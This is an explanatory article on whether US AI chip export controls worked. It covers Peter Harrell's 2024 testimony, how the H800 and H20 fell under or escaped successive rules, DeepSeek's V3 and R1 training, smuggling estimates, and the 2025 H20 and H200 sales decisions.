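# Peter Harrell on DeepSeek and whether chip export controls are working

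## Peter Harrell and the chip controls of 2022 to January 2025

Peter Harrell is an American lawyer and former White House official who comments on US export controls, which forbid sending certain goods or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so. Since October 2022, the United States has used these controls to limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two AI models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American models, and many people asked whether the controls had failed. The answer depends partly on which chips the rules covered each year and partly on what people had expected the rules to achieve. Harrell had publicly stated his own expectations some months earlier.

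Harrell was senior director for international economics at the White House from January 2021 through 2022, in a post shared between the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Peter Harrell*, an official biography from May 2024, lists his work there on supply chains, telecommunications strategy, a data privacy agreement with the European Union, the committee that reviews foreign investment in US companies, and the sanctions and export controls on Russia after it invaded Ukraine. It does not mention the chip controls on China, although the first of them came out while he was in the job. He had earlier worked on sanctions as a deputy assistant secretary at the State Department from 2012 to 2014.

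After the White House, Harrell became a nonresident fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank he has since left. He is a visiting scholar at Georgetown Law and a practising attorney who advises companies and investors on sanctions and trade compliance. He also hosts a podcast called Security Economics, according to a profile of him by ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

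### The October 2022 test and the chip that passed it

Training an AI model, which means building it from data, takes thousands of chips working on the same calculation and constantly exchanging partial results. The speed of training therefore depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast it passes data to other chips, which is called its interconnect bandwidth. If the links are slow, even fast chips spend some of their time waiting for data.

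The first rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, and it used both measures. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions at once:

- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more, adding up traffic in both directions;
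- a processing score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

In an example BIS gave, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800, exactly at the threshold. Officials would refuse most licences by default. The stated reasons were that China was using advanced computing for weapons design, including nuclear weapons, for military planning, and for surveillance of its own citizens.

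Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI work, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth. It scores 4,992 and narrowly meets both conditions. Its successor, the H100, meets both by a wide margin, at about 989 trillion operations and 900 gigabytes per second.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions. Nvidia designed the H800 to avoid the second by cutting the H100's interconnect bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, below the limit of 600. It left the calculating speed unchanged, so the processing score stayed at 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold. The H800's Chinese buyers, including DeepSeek, could therefore lawfully get a chip that calculated as fast as the one the United States had just denied them, provided their engineers could work with slower links.

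### October 2023: the loophole closes

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test. It announced the change in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the press release for the new package. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quoted the agency as saying that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

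The replacement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), keeps the processing score under a new name, total processing performance. The new formula counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step and then doubles the result, so ordinary data-centre chips get the same score as before. A score of 4,800 is now enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls, and the H800 scores 15,824.

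The rule has a second test, which the law firm Baker McKenzie explained as a guard against using many small chips in place of one restricted chip. If a manufacturer cut an H100 into four equal pieces and sold them separately, each piece would score 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold. To stop this, BIS added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 15,824 ÷ 814, or about 19.4, and each piece would have the same density. Any chip with a density of 5.92 or more needs a licence once its score reaches 1,600.

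A lower band covers weaker data-centre chips. A chip falls into it with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. In both cases the density must be under 5.92. A seller of these chips can notify BIS and wait 25 days to learn whether the sale may go ahead without a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell outside the lower band. Its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 is just below 3.2. The table uses rounded, commonly reported Nvidia ratings for the data-centre version of each chip.

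| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | Density | Memory speed (TB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | 2.0 | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | 3.35 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | 3.35 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | 4.0 | No licence | No licence |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing score, which makes it a poor chip for training. But its memory is faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits inference (running a finished model to get answers), because the chip must repeatedly read the model's stored numbers from memory. Neither the 2022 test nor the 2023 test measured memory speed, and the H20 remained on sale in China until the licence decisions of 2025.

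### Memory, tools, foundries and the rest of the world

The Biden administration's last rules restricted items that the chip thresholds did not cover. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers package alongside an AI chip, and two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment. It also added about 140 companies and other organisations to the Entity List, its register of foreign buyers who need a licence. The memory rule applied to memory sold on its own, which Chinese designers such as Huawei needed for their AI chips, but not to memory already packaged inside an H20.

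Two more rules followed in January 2025. One concerned foundries, which make chips that other companies design. A foundry can't easily tell from a design file who will end up with the chip, and Chinese designers had reportedly used intermediaries to get advanced chips made in Taiwan. The rule required foundries to presume that any chip made with sufficiently advanced technology was a restricted AI chip. A customer could overcome the presumption if it was a designer BIS had approved, or if a trusted firm confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

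The other was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited AI chip exports to most of the world. It set few limits for close allies, a presumption of refusal for arms-embargoed countries, including China, and national caps on imported computing power for everyone else. It was partly meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries or renting them there. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

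Throughout, the administration was trying to limit Chinese AI without speeding up Chinese chipmaking, which was difficult because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia is a new customer for Huawei. The 2022 rule therefore restricted chipmaking tools as well as chips, and BIS wrote that China's ability to make such chips at home would be contrary to US national security. In the public comments, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by US firms. BIS answered that it shared the concern about controls that only the United States imposes, and that it meant to keep them focused. A threshold helps a little because Chinese buyers can still buy some American chips, though they can also use those chips to train models.

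### What Harrell said in 2024

In *Testimony of Peter E. Harrell*, written in May 2024 for the US-China commission, which advises Congress, Harrell (2024) said that the chip controls "have the hallmarks of a successful export control strategy". He said their objective was clear: to slow the development of China's semiconductor and AI technologies. They also worked through products that China could not readily make for itself, and they applied to the whole country. Earlier controls, which named particular Chinese firms, were getting harder to enforce because goods could move undetected from one Chinese company to another.

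He also defended revising the rules every year, though critics took the 2023 revision as a sign that the 2022 rule had been botched. He thought export controls would almost always start fairly narrow and be revised to close gaps as they were found, avoiding the unintended damage that a sweeping first version might do to trade with an economy as large as China's. He had given similar advice that January in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Examining the Flow of U.S. Money Into China's Military Might* (2024), where he supported limits on US investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He urged Congress to begin with those sectors and add others later.

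Another part of the same testimony raises a problem with this. Harrell warned against long gaps between announcing a control and enforcing it, because buyers use the gap to stockpile. Huawei had built up a reserve of Western chips before the 2020 controls against it took effect, and Chinese chipmakers had hurried to buy equipment before Japanese and Dutch controls arrived. BIS made the same argument when companies asked for more notice of the 2022 rule, saying that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stock up on tools and supercomputer parts. But a rule that starts narrow and has its gaps closed a year later also gives buyers time. Chinese firms could legally buy the H800 for months before the 2023 revision. Harrell didn't name the H800 in his testimony, and he did say that the benefit of a stockpile fades as firms run through it, though how fast it fades matters a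 good deal because chips stay useful for several years.

Harrell was less worried than some about the United States acting before its allies. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, followed with broadly similar but less strict controls that still let their citizens service equipment already in China. Harrell thought allied governments sometimes won't act until the United States has, so going first is acceptable if there is a plausible plan for getting them to follow.

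Most of his proposed fixes concerned enforcement. Congress or the president could authorise sanctions on companies in third countries that sell high-end chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Manufacturers could fit sensitive equipment with location trackers and remote "kill switches". He also proposed that BIS hire economists to estimate what each control would cost, since compliance takes money from research, and foreign firms may design American parts out of their products if the rules become too burdensome. He thought these costs were real but easy to exaggerate, and compared them with the trillions of dollars that a war over Taiwan might cost.

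### Four meanings of "working"

A week later, at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024), one commissioner asked the witnesses for a letter grade on how effective the controls were. Harrell asked to hear first from Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, who replied that the controls had to be judged technology by technology. When his turn came, Harrell talked about how to use large fines. Neither gave a grade, and it would have been hard to give one, because people who say that the chip controls are "working" can mean at least four different things.

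They may mean that the controls deny Chinese companies the chips. This is the easiest meaning to check, at least in principle, by counting chips. Smuggled H100s count against the controls. The rule allowed the H800s bought in early 2023, so those count against how BIS wrote the rule rather than how it was enforced. Harrell's evidence from Russia suggests that complete denial is hard to achieve. He cited a Kyiv School of Economics study of about 2,800 foreign components from Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine, which found that 95% of the components came from Western firms.

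Harrell's own stated aim for the chip controls was delay, which raises a separate question of whether Chinese models arrive later than they would have without the controls. No one can observe when they would have arrived, so a strong Chinese model is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because it may have come a year late. Harrell's nearest example suggests that a delay may not last long. He told the commission that limits on exports to Huawei and on investment in it had slowed the company "for a couple of years", after which it adapted and resumed expanding abroad, so he wanted more pressure on it. Wolf's general view was that most US controls are very disruptive in the first year or so and then weaken as foreign suppliers see a market. He said this can take anywhere from two days to twenty years.

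Controls can also make developers' work harder or more expensive without stopping or delaying it. A developer with H800s has to spend engineering time working around the slow links, and a developer with smuggled chips pays the smuggler. Harrell counted this kind of effect as success in the case of Russia. By late 2023, Russia's imports of battlefield goods had recovered to about 10% below their pre-war level, and imports of critical components to about 29% below. He still judged the controls useful because they had eroded Russia's arms industry, even though the war went on. By that standard, the chip controls could be worthwhile even if a Chinese lab released an excellent model.

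The remaining meaning of "working" concerns the American lead in total compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. One lab's model is weak evidence about this lead, since a country may have enough chips for one good training run but too few to run dozens of experiments or serve hundreds of millions of users. Harrell reminded the commission that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had changed the American goal in semiconductors from staying a couple of generations ahead of China to staying as far ahead as possible. The old goal allowed sales to resume once the lead was big enough, but the new one sets no such point, so each sale has to bring enough benefit to justify shrinking the lead.

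But a lead also depends on how fast the leading country moves, and Harrell considered domestic investment and innovation more important than export controls for keeping the American lead. He pointed out that no control can keep from China "a technology that China simply invents first".

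## What DeepSeek's models showed about the controls

A search of Harrell's published work and press quotations found no comment by him on V3 or R1 from December 2024 to spring 2025, when others were arguing over DeepSeek. His posts on X and his podcast archive may contain one. His detailed remarks on chip sales to China come from an August 2025 discussion hosted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

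DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Within a week, its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, and Nvidia had lost about $600 billion in market value in a single day. Gregory Allen recounts this in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS. Much of the alarm came from the training cost that DeepSeek had published for V3 a month earlier.

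### The $5.6 million figure

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company said that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The main training run took 2,664,000 chip-hours, extending the model to longer documents took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. That makes 2,788,000 in all, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

- 2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000
- 2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or about 57 days

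The $5.6 million figure is roughly the cost of renting the chips for the run that succeeded. DeepSeek itself said that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) pointed out in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, that it also excludes staff, data centres and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip consultancy, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times as much, though those servers also did many other jobs.

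DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason. It gave the model maths, coding and logic problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right, without showing it how. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company reported that a first version trained this way rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, while its chains of reasoning grew longer. R1 itself also learned from readable worked examples. A later version of the paper puts R1's training at 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

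R1 mattered for the controls in two ways. Sheehan judged it roughly level with o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released only the previous September. Reasoning models also need a lot of compute for inference, because they write out long chains of thought before answering, and chips like the H20 are good at inference.

People attributed DeepSeek's success to chips it had bought before the rules covered them, to smuggling, and to clever engineering. All three explanations could be true, but they point to different policies.

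### Chips bought in time

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. High-Flyer had about 1,000 AI chips in 2019 and more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, months before the first controls. Only four other companies in China, all big technology firms, had that many. DeepSeek still used the A100s when developing R1, to test its training method on a smaller model before using the H800s.

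Nvidia could sell H800s to China because of the gap in the October 2022 rule. The officials who wrote the rule had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, because designing a new chip usually takes years. Government sources told CSIS that they hadn't realised Nvidia could alter chips it had already made. Nvidia's chips contain tiny electrical fuses that let it switch off faulty parts. By blowing fuses on A100s to slow their links, Nvidia produced a legal version, the A800, almost at once. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Former officials said the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government didn't correct the rule until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over that year exceeded $9 billion, although that includes chips that have little to do with AI.

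In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist (2025) attribute both V3 and R1 to H800s that DeepSeek bought in this window. They put the H800's performance only 10 to 30% below that of the chips available elsewhere.

If they are right, the main lesson is about timing. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, argues that if the Commerce Department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train on H20s, which have 6.7 times less processing power than the H100. Training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about 380 days instead of 57. That is a serious obstacle, but DeepSeek could have overcome much of it by buying more chips. Around 13,700 H20s would have finished in 57 days, ignoring the added difficulty of coordinating so many, and Reuters reported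 that Nvidia shipped a million H20s in 2024. Closing the H800 gap alone would probably have made V3 later and more expensive without preventing it.

Lin and Heim wanted the H20 restricted as well, mostly because of its fast memory. They also complained that the government had repeated its mistake with high-bandwidth memory. Reports of a coming ban appeared in July 2024 and the rule arrived in December, which gave Chinese buyers five months to stock up. Harrell had warned Congress's China commission about this kind of delay in May 2024.

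### Smuggled chips

As long as Chinese companies could buy the H800 legally, they had little reason to pay a smuggler for the H100. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources said that big operations were running by early 2024. In one case, which Grunewald and Fist retell from the news site The Information, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped it set up a shell company with a website, and rented data-centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

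Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range and calculates the total, producing a spread of totals. In the main route they modeled, 38 to 150 sellers in China each move 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the second, one to ten cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia act as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99% of them. They gave a 75% chance that only the first route operated at scale, a 20% chance that both did, and a 5% chance that the whole framework was wrong.

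The estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips depends heavily on how many each seller moves. The low figure of 17 chips a month matches the average in press reports, about 200 a year, and 70 sellers at that rate would bring in only 14,000. Reaching 140,000 requires assuming that orders in the thousands, a few of which journalists had documented, were fairly common. The paper also concedes that it probably underestimates how hard smuggling is. The total is therefore an informed guess, but there is better evidence that smuggling was substantial. Six news outlets had reported it independently, and Singapore had charged three people over servers worth $390 million.

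The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40%. The rest came from legally sold H20s and Huawei's chips, many of which the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made.

These figures describe China as a whole, and much less is certain about DeepSeek's own chips. The company says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s. It would have a motive to say so even if it were false, since selling H100s to China has never been legal. But the industry analyst Ben Thompson noted that many of V3's design choices suit chips with slow links, which is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, though it doesn't show what else the company owns. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, said DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 30,000 H20s and at least 10,000 each of the A100, the H800 and the H100. Of these, only the H100s would have had to be smuggled.

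Congress did not settle which chips DeepSeek used. On 29 January 2025 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP, a panel on competition with China, wrote that DeepSeek's new model had made extensive use of H20s. DeepSeek says it trained R1 on 512 H800s, although it could have used H20s to serve the model to customers. In April the committee published a report that highlighted DeepSeek's use of export-controlled Nvidia chips, according to *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025), a summary by the law firm Mintz. It is also still unclear how many chips have reached China. Senators were asking Nvidia's chief executive about this in December 2026, and McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) examined the questions that remained.

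To the extent that smuggling explains Chinese progress, the remedy is better enforcement, and there was much to improve. BIS spent about $55 million on export enforcement in 2024, while Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases. One American officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist proposed a larger budget, rewards for whistleblowers, and software that lets a chip's owner prove it is not in China. Harrell had suggested location trackers for sensitive equipment a year earlier.

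### Working around slow links

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are divided among many small sub-networks called experts. Each token, meaning a word or part of a word, passes through only a few experts, so the model uses only about 37 billion parameters to process it. This saves a lot of calculation, but the experts sit on different chips, which have to send tokens to one another. DeepSeek found that, without countermeasures, this communication would take about as long as the calculation.

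DeepSeek reduced the time its chips spent waiting for data mainly through a scheduling method called DualPipe. It pairs small chunks of work so that a chip calculates on one chunk while the data for another is in transit. When this is done well, it eliminates nearly all the waiting.

DeepSeek also limited traffic between its nodes, which are groups of eight chips. Data moves at 160 gigabytes per second inside a node (the H800's rated 400 is a theoretical peak that counts both directions) but at only 50 between nodes, so DeepSeek let each token visit at most four nodes. A token crosses the slower link once for each node, then reaches the experts there over the faster links. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and reduces memory use. In trial runs on smaller models, this changed the training error by less than 0.25%.

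Only part of this was a response to export controls. Nvidia had slowed the links inside the node to comply with the 2022 rule. The limit of 50 gigabytes per second between nodes comes from the network equipment, so a cluster of H100s on the same network would have it too.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, whose results were similar or worse. Llama took 11 times as many hours, but it also uses 11 times as many parameters on every token (405 billion, against V3's 37 billion), and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek's H800s therefore did about as much work per hour as Meta's H100s. The engineering, helped by 8-bit arithmetic, seems to have roughly made up for the slower links, while most of the saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. Google researchers had published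 work on that design years before the controls.

More efficient training also helps labs that have more chips. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the compute, a lab with 2,000 chips can train a model that used to need 20,000. A lab with 200,000, the size of xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis in early 2025, can train one that used to need two million. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American labs could adopt them. Lin and Heim at RAND placed V3 in a long trend in which the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months for 12 years. Those 18 halvings cut the compute needed about 262,000-fold, and the leading companies kept buying more chips throughout.

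This argument is weaker if a model only has to be good enough. Sheehan distinguished the race to build the most powerful model from the race to build cheap, useful ones. In the second race, a tenfold saving may matter most to the lab that was short of chips. The argument is also weaker if a lab can catch up by training on the outputs of a competitor's models, a practice known as distillation, which chip export controls do little to stop. OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Allen at CSIS thought the evidence was quite strong, because early DeepSeek models often replied "I'm ChatGPT" when users asked what they were. A model could also learn that reply from web pages containing ChatGPT's answers.

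### Did the controls backfire?

In *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025), published nine days after R1 came out, John Villasenor argued that scarcity fosters innovation and that the controls might have pushed DeepSeek to innovate. Engineers who can't simply add more chips have to look for better methods, and DeepSeek's engineers had found some. He expected China to make its own leading-edge chips eventually, which would give it both the chips and the methods. Until then, Chinese companies could use the black market or rent computing power abroad. He wanted the United States to stay ahead through investment and friendly regulation.

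DeepSeek's work on communication and 8-bit training gives him some support, and Allen accepted that the H800's limits had steered Chinese firms towards this kind of research. It is harder to show that the controls made them much more efficient than they would have been anyway. Every leading lab works on efficiency because it saves money, and High-Flyer was already reducing delays in its trading computers before the controls existed. Lin and Heim added that if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field. That reply is less convincing than their others, because DeepSeek was a young company with far fewer chips than its American rivals and had just come close to matching them.

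In July 2024, five months before V3, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". CSIS also cites him as saying that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power for the same result, and attributes this to the use of H800s. That is hard to reconcile with the 10 to 30% gap that Grunewald and Fist give, or with the Llama comparison. Still, his complaint about the bans is good evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek. It doesn't refute Villasenor's longer-term argument, because a shortage of chips can make a company more skilled even if it wants more of them.

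But that argument depends on Chinese chips becoming a viable alternative. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of the 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips. Lin and Heim noted that Huawei's 910B was just 1.2 times better than its predecessor, while industry leaders were tripling performance with each generation. Allen was more worried. Huawei's founder had told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his concerns about chip supply, and Allen thought Washington should take that seriously.

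Lin and Heim concluded that DeepSeek had exposed gaps and late rules, so the government should tighten the controls and give BIS more staff and technical expertise. The history of the H800 supports their claim that the rules came late. But their argument risks being circular, because a weak Chinese model would count as success and a strong one as a reason to tighten the controls. Winter-Levy made a testable prediction that a gap might reopen in America's favour as US companies moved to newer chips that China could not buy.

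Allen thought controls could slow and disrupt Chinese efforts but not stop them. He blamed V3 largely on the flawed 2022 rule, and took DeepSeek's outages and its suspension of new sign-ups after R1 as a sign that the controls were working. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a chip shortage was far more likely. He also argued that, however good DeepSeek's models were, the controls left more chips for other customers, usually American ones, because Nvidia could not make enough to meet demand. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026), a later study for the same think tank, likewise concluded that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. Like Villasenor, Wessner wanted sustained investment in American innovation, though alongside targeted restrictions.

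Some of the disagreement was about what the controls were for. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley called DeepSeek "an export control failure" because a Chinese company had obtained chips that the rules should have denied it. In May 2025 Helen Toner, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a House subcommittee that the controls had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of being one, despite imperfect enforcement (Export Compliance Daily, *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead*, 2025). Sheehan and Winter-Levy offered a way to reconcile such verdicts. They argued that DeepSeek cast doubt on the optimistic theory that controls could keep China from training any highly capable model, but not on the more realistic theory that controls could slow the spread of powerful AI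 through China's economy and military.

Harrell's stated aim in 2024, to slow China down, is closer to the realistic theory. Even by that standard, R1 was awkward for supporters of the controls because it appeared about four months after o1. Sheehan observed that Chinese companies had taken far longer to catch up with American models in earlier years.

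## Harrell on selling H20 chips to China, and what followed

After R1, the main chip in dispute was the H20, which Nvidia could still legally sell to China when President Biden left office in January 2025. In April, after reports that Nvidia was about to sell China millions of H20s, the Trump administration told the company it now needed a licence and implied that it wouldn't get one. In July the administration reversed itself. In August the Financial Times reported that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales.

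Sam Winter-Levy gave most of this history in Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast discussion that Lawfare published on 19 August, with Harrell and Janet Egan of CNAS as the other guests. Winter-Levy said Biden officials had argued fiercely over the H20 and would probably have banned it with another year in office. Accounts differed on why the Trump administration changed its policy in July. The chips may have been part of its trade talks with China, or officials may have changed how they weighed hurting Chinese AI companies against helping Chinese chipmakers.

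### Why the H20's memory mattered

To produce each token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses from memory and do about two operations with it. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, which take up 37 gigabytes if each is an 8-bit number. For a single user, that gives these rough limits:

- H20 memory: 4,000 ÷ 37 ≈ 108 tokens per second
- H100 memory: 3,350 ÷ 37 ≈ 90 tokens per second
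- H20 arithmetic: 296 trillion ÷ 74 billion = 4,000 tokens per second

The H20's weak processing hardly matters here, because the chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. Real systems are slower, since V3 is too big for one chip. The H20's advantage also shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them, so calculating speed matters more.

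Egan argued that inference chips would help China build better models as well as run them. Developers use inference to generate synthetic data and test ideas for the next training run. In R1's training, for example, the model wrote out answers to many problems.

Alan Rozenshtein, the host, asked whether R1 had shown that the controls were ineffective. Winter-Levy replied that China was short of compute. He said the administration expected Huawei to make only about 200,000 AI chips that year, compared with millions from Nvidia, and that nearly every Chinese AI company had named access to chips as its main obstacle. Egan said the general understanding was that DeepSeek had trained on H100s that were either bought before the controls took full effect or smuggled. DeepSeek says it used H800s. Harrell didn't address the question, and said at the end that he deferred to the other two on AI.

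### Harrell's view of the H20

He had been more forthcoming on 11 August, in an interview with TBPN, a daily technology talk show. He judged from Nvidia's statements about its potential sales to China that the controls had clearly reduced Chinese access to chips, though not to zero. Nvidia's lost sales support this but overstate the effect, since smuggled and Chinese-made chips replaced some of what Nvidia couldn't sell.

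Harrell didn't mention DeepSeek in the interview, but he said Chinese developers had started building models that need less compute. He said the other side generally adapts to export controls, and then the government has to adapt too. If so, an efficient Chinese model is an expected response to the controls and doesn't by itself show that they failed.

He also explained why the Biden administration had been so strict. Many of the relevant officials expected AI to start improving itself within a few years, perhaps in 2027 or 2030. If they were right, a lead of 18 months or even 12 would matter enormously. They targeted chips because Chinese chips were three to five years behind and the alternatives were worse. The United States can't stop China from having good engineers, and models are software, which is very hard to control.

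Harrell was describing his former colleagues' beliefs and didn't say whether he shared them. By their reasoning, the value of the controls depends heavily on how fast AI develops. Winter-Levy similarly told Lawfare that deals like the one over the H20 make much more sense if AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology.

Harrell favoured restricting the H20 but said he could see the arguments on both sides. The chip was no longer cutting-edge, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the United States should want China to depend on American chips because otherwise Huawei would get the sales. Harrell took this argument seriously and thought Huang made it in good faith as well as out of commercial interest.

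He saw no good argument for the 15%. If selling H20s endangers national security, paying the government doesn't reduce the danger. Downgrading the chip further or limiting who could buy it might, though he thought such limits would be very hard to enforce. If the sales are safe and the aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, the fee works against that aim by making them more expensive relative to Chinese ones.

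The last point depends on who pays the 15% fee. To keep the same revenue per chip, Nvidia would have to raise its price by about 18% (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.18). But Harrell told Lawfare that Nvidia could absorb the fee, because the H20 was an old design that cost little to make. Egan had read that Nvidia was already discounting its chips in China to win customers. If Nvidia absorbed the fee, Chinese buyers would pay the same as before and have no new reason to switch to Huawei, though Harrell's security objection would still apply.

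He also thought the fee gave the government a bad incentive. Commerce officials are supposed to judge whether an export is dangerous, and a share of the proceeds gives them a reason to approve sales they would otherwise refuse. In his reading, Trump accepted Huang's case for selling the chips and then saw a chance to collect a commission.

The commission was small by government standards. Winter-Levy put Nvidia's lost H20 sales at about $15 billion and the government's share at about $600 million, but a 15% commission on $15 billion is $2.25 billion. Even that is only about 0.03% of annual federal spending, so he was still right that the money was a poor return for millions of chips.

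### Could the government charge for a licence?

Harrell thought the arrangement was probably illegal if it worked as the press described, though he warned that the actual terms were still unknown. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which provides the legal basis for the chip controls, prohibits the Commerce Department from charging a fee in connection with a licence (50 U.S.C. 4815(c)). He found it very hard to reconcile this ban with a payment Nvidia had to make to get a licence.

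The Constitution is another obstacle, because Article I, Section 9 forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". Harrell traced the clause to colonial anger at British taxes on American exports. He looked for a precedent for taxing exports on this scale and found none. Arms exporters pay the State Department about $4,000 a year to register, but that fee only covers the cost of handling their paperwork.

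Harrell saw two possible replies for the government. Factories in Taiwan make the H20, so arguably nobody exports it from a US state. Nvidia sends the design abroad from California, but a design is intellectual property and arguably not an "article". He thought a challenger should probably win anyway.

First, though, someone would have to sue and show that the fee had harmed them. Nvidia had the clearest claim but little reason to bring it, since it was choosing between 85% of its China revenue and none. Harrell thought a competitor or a chip reseller might be able to sue, but only after applying for a licence and being asked for the same 15%. He expected a lawsuit if the government extended the idea to other exports, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just suggested it might.

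### The H200 decision

Harrell returned to the subject on 6 November 2025 in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode mostly about tariffs. Trump had recently met Xi Jinping without appearing to offer him Nvidia's best chips, and Harrell called this very important for national security. He said the United States should neither sell China its most advanced chips nor bargain over them in trade talks. He liked the idea of Congress making the issue non-negotiable, since American negotiators could then say the decision wasn't theirs. But he worried that Huang might be back in the Oval Office in three weeks, reopening the question.

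Trump did reopen it about a month later. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has faster memory. Tom's Hardware's *Trump approves Nvidia H20 exports to China* puts it at roughly six times as powerful as the H20. The government's share rose to 25%. That morning, federal prosecutors in Houston had announced the disruption of a ring smuggling H100s and H200s to China, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

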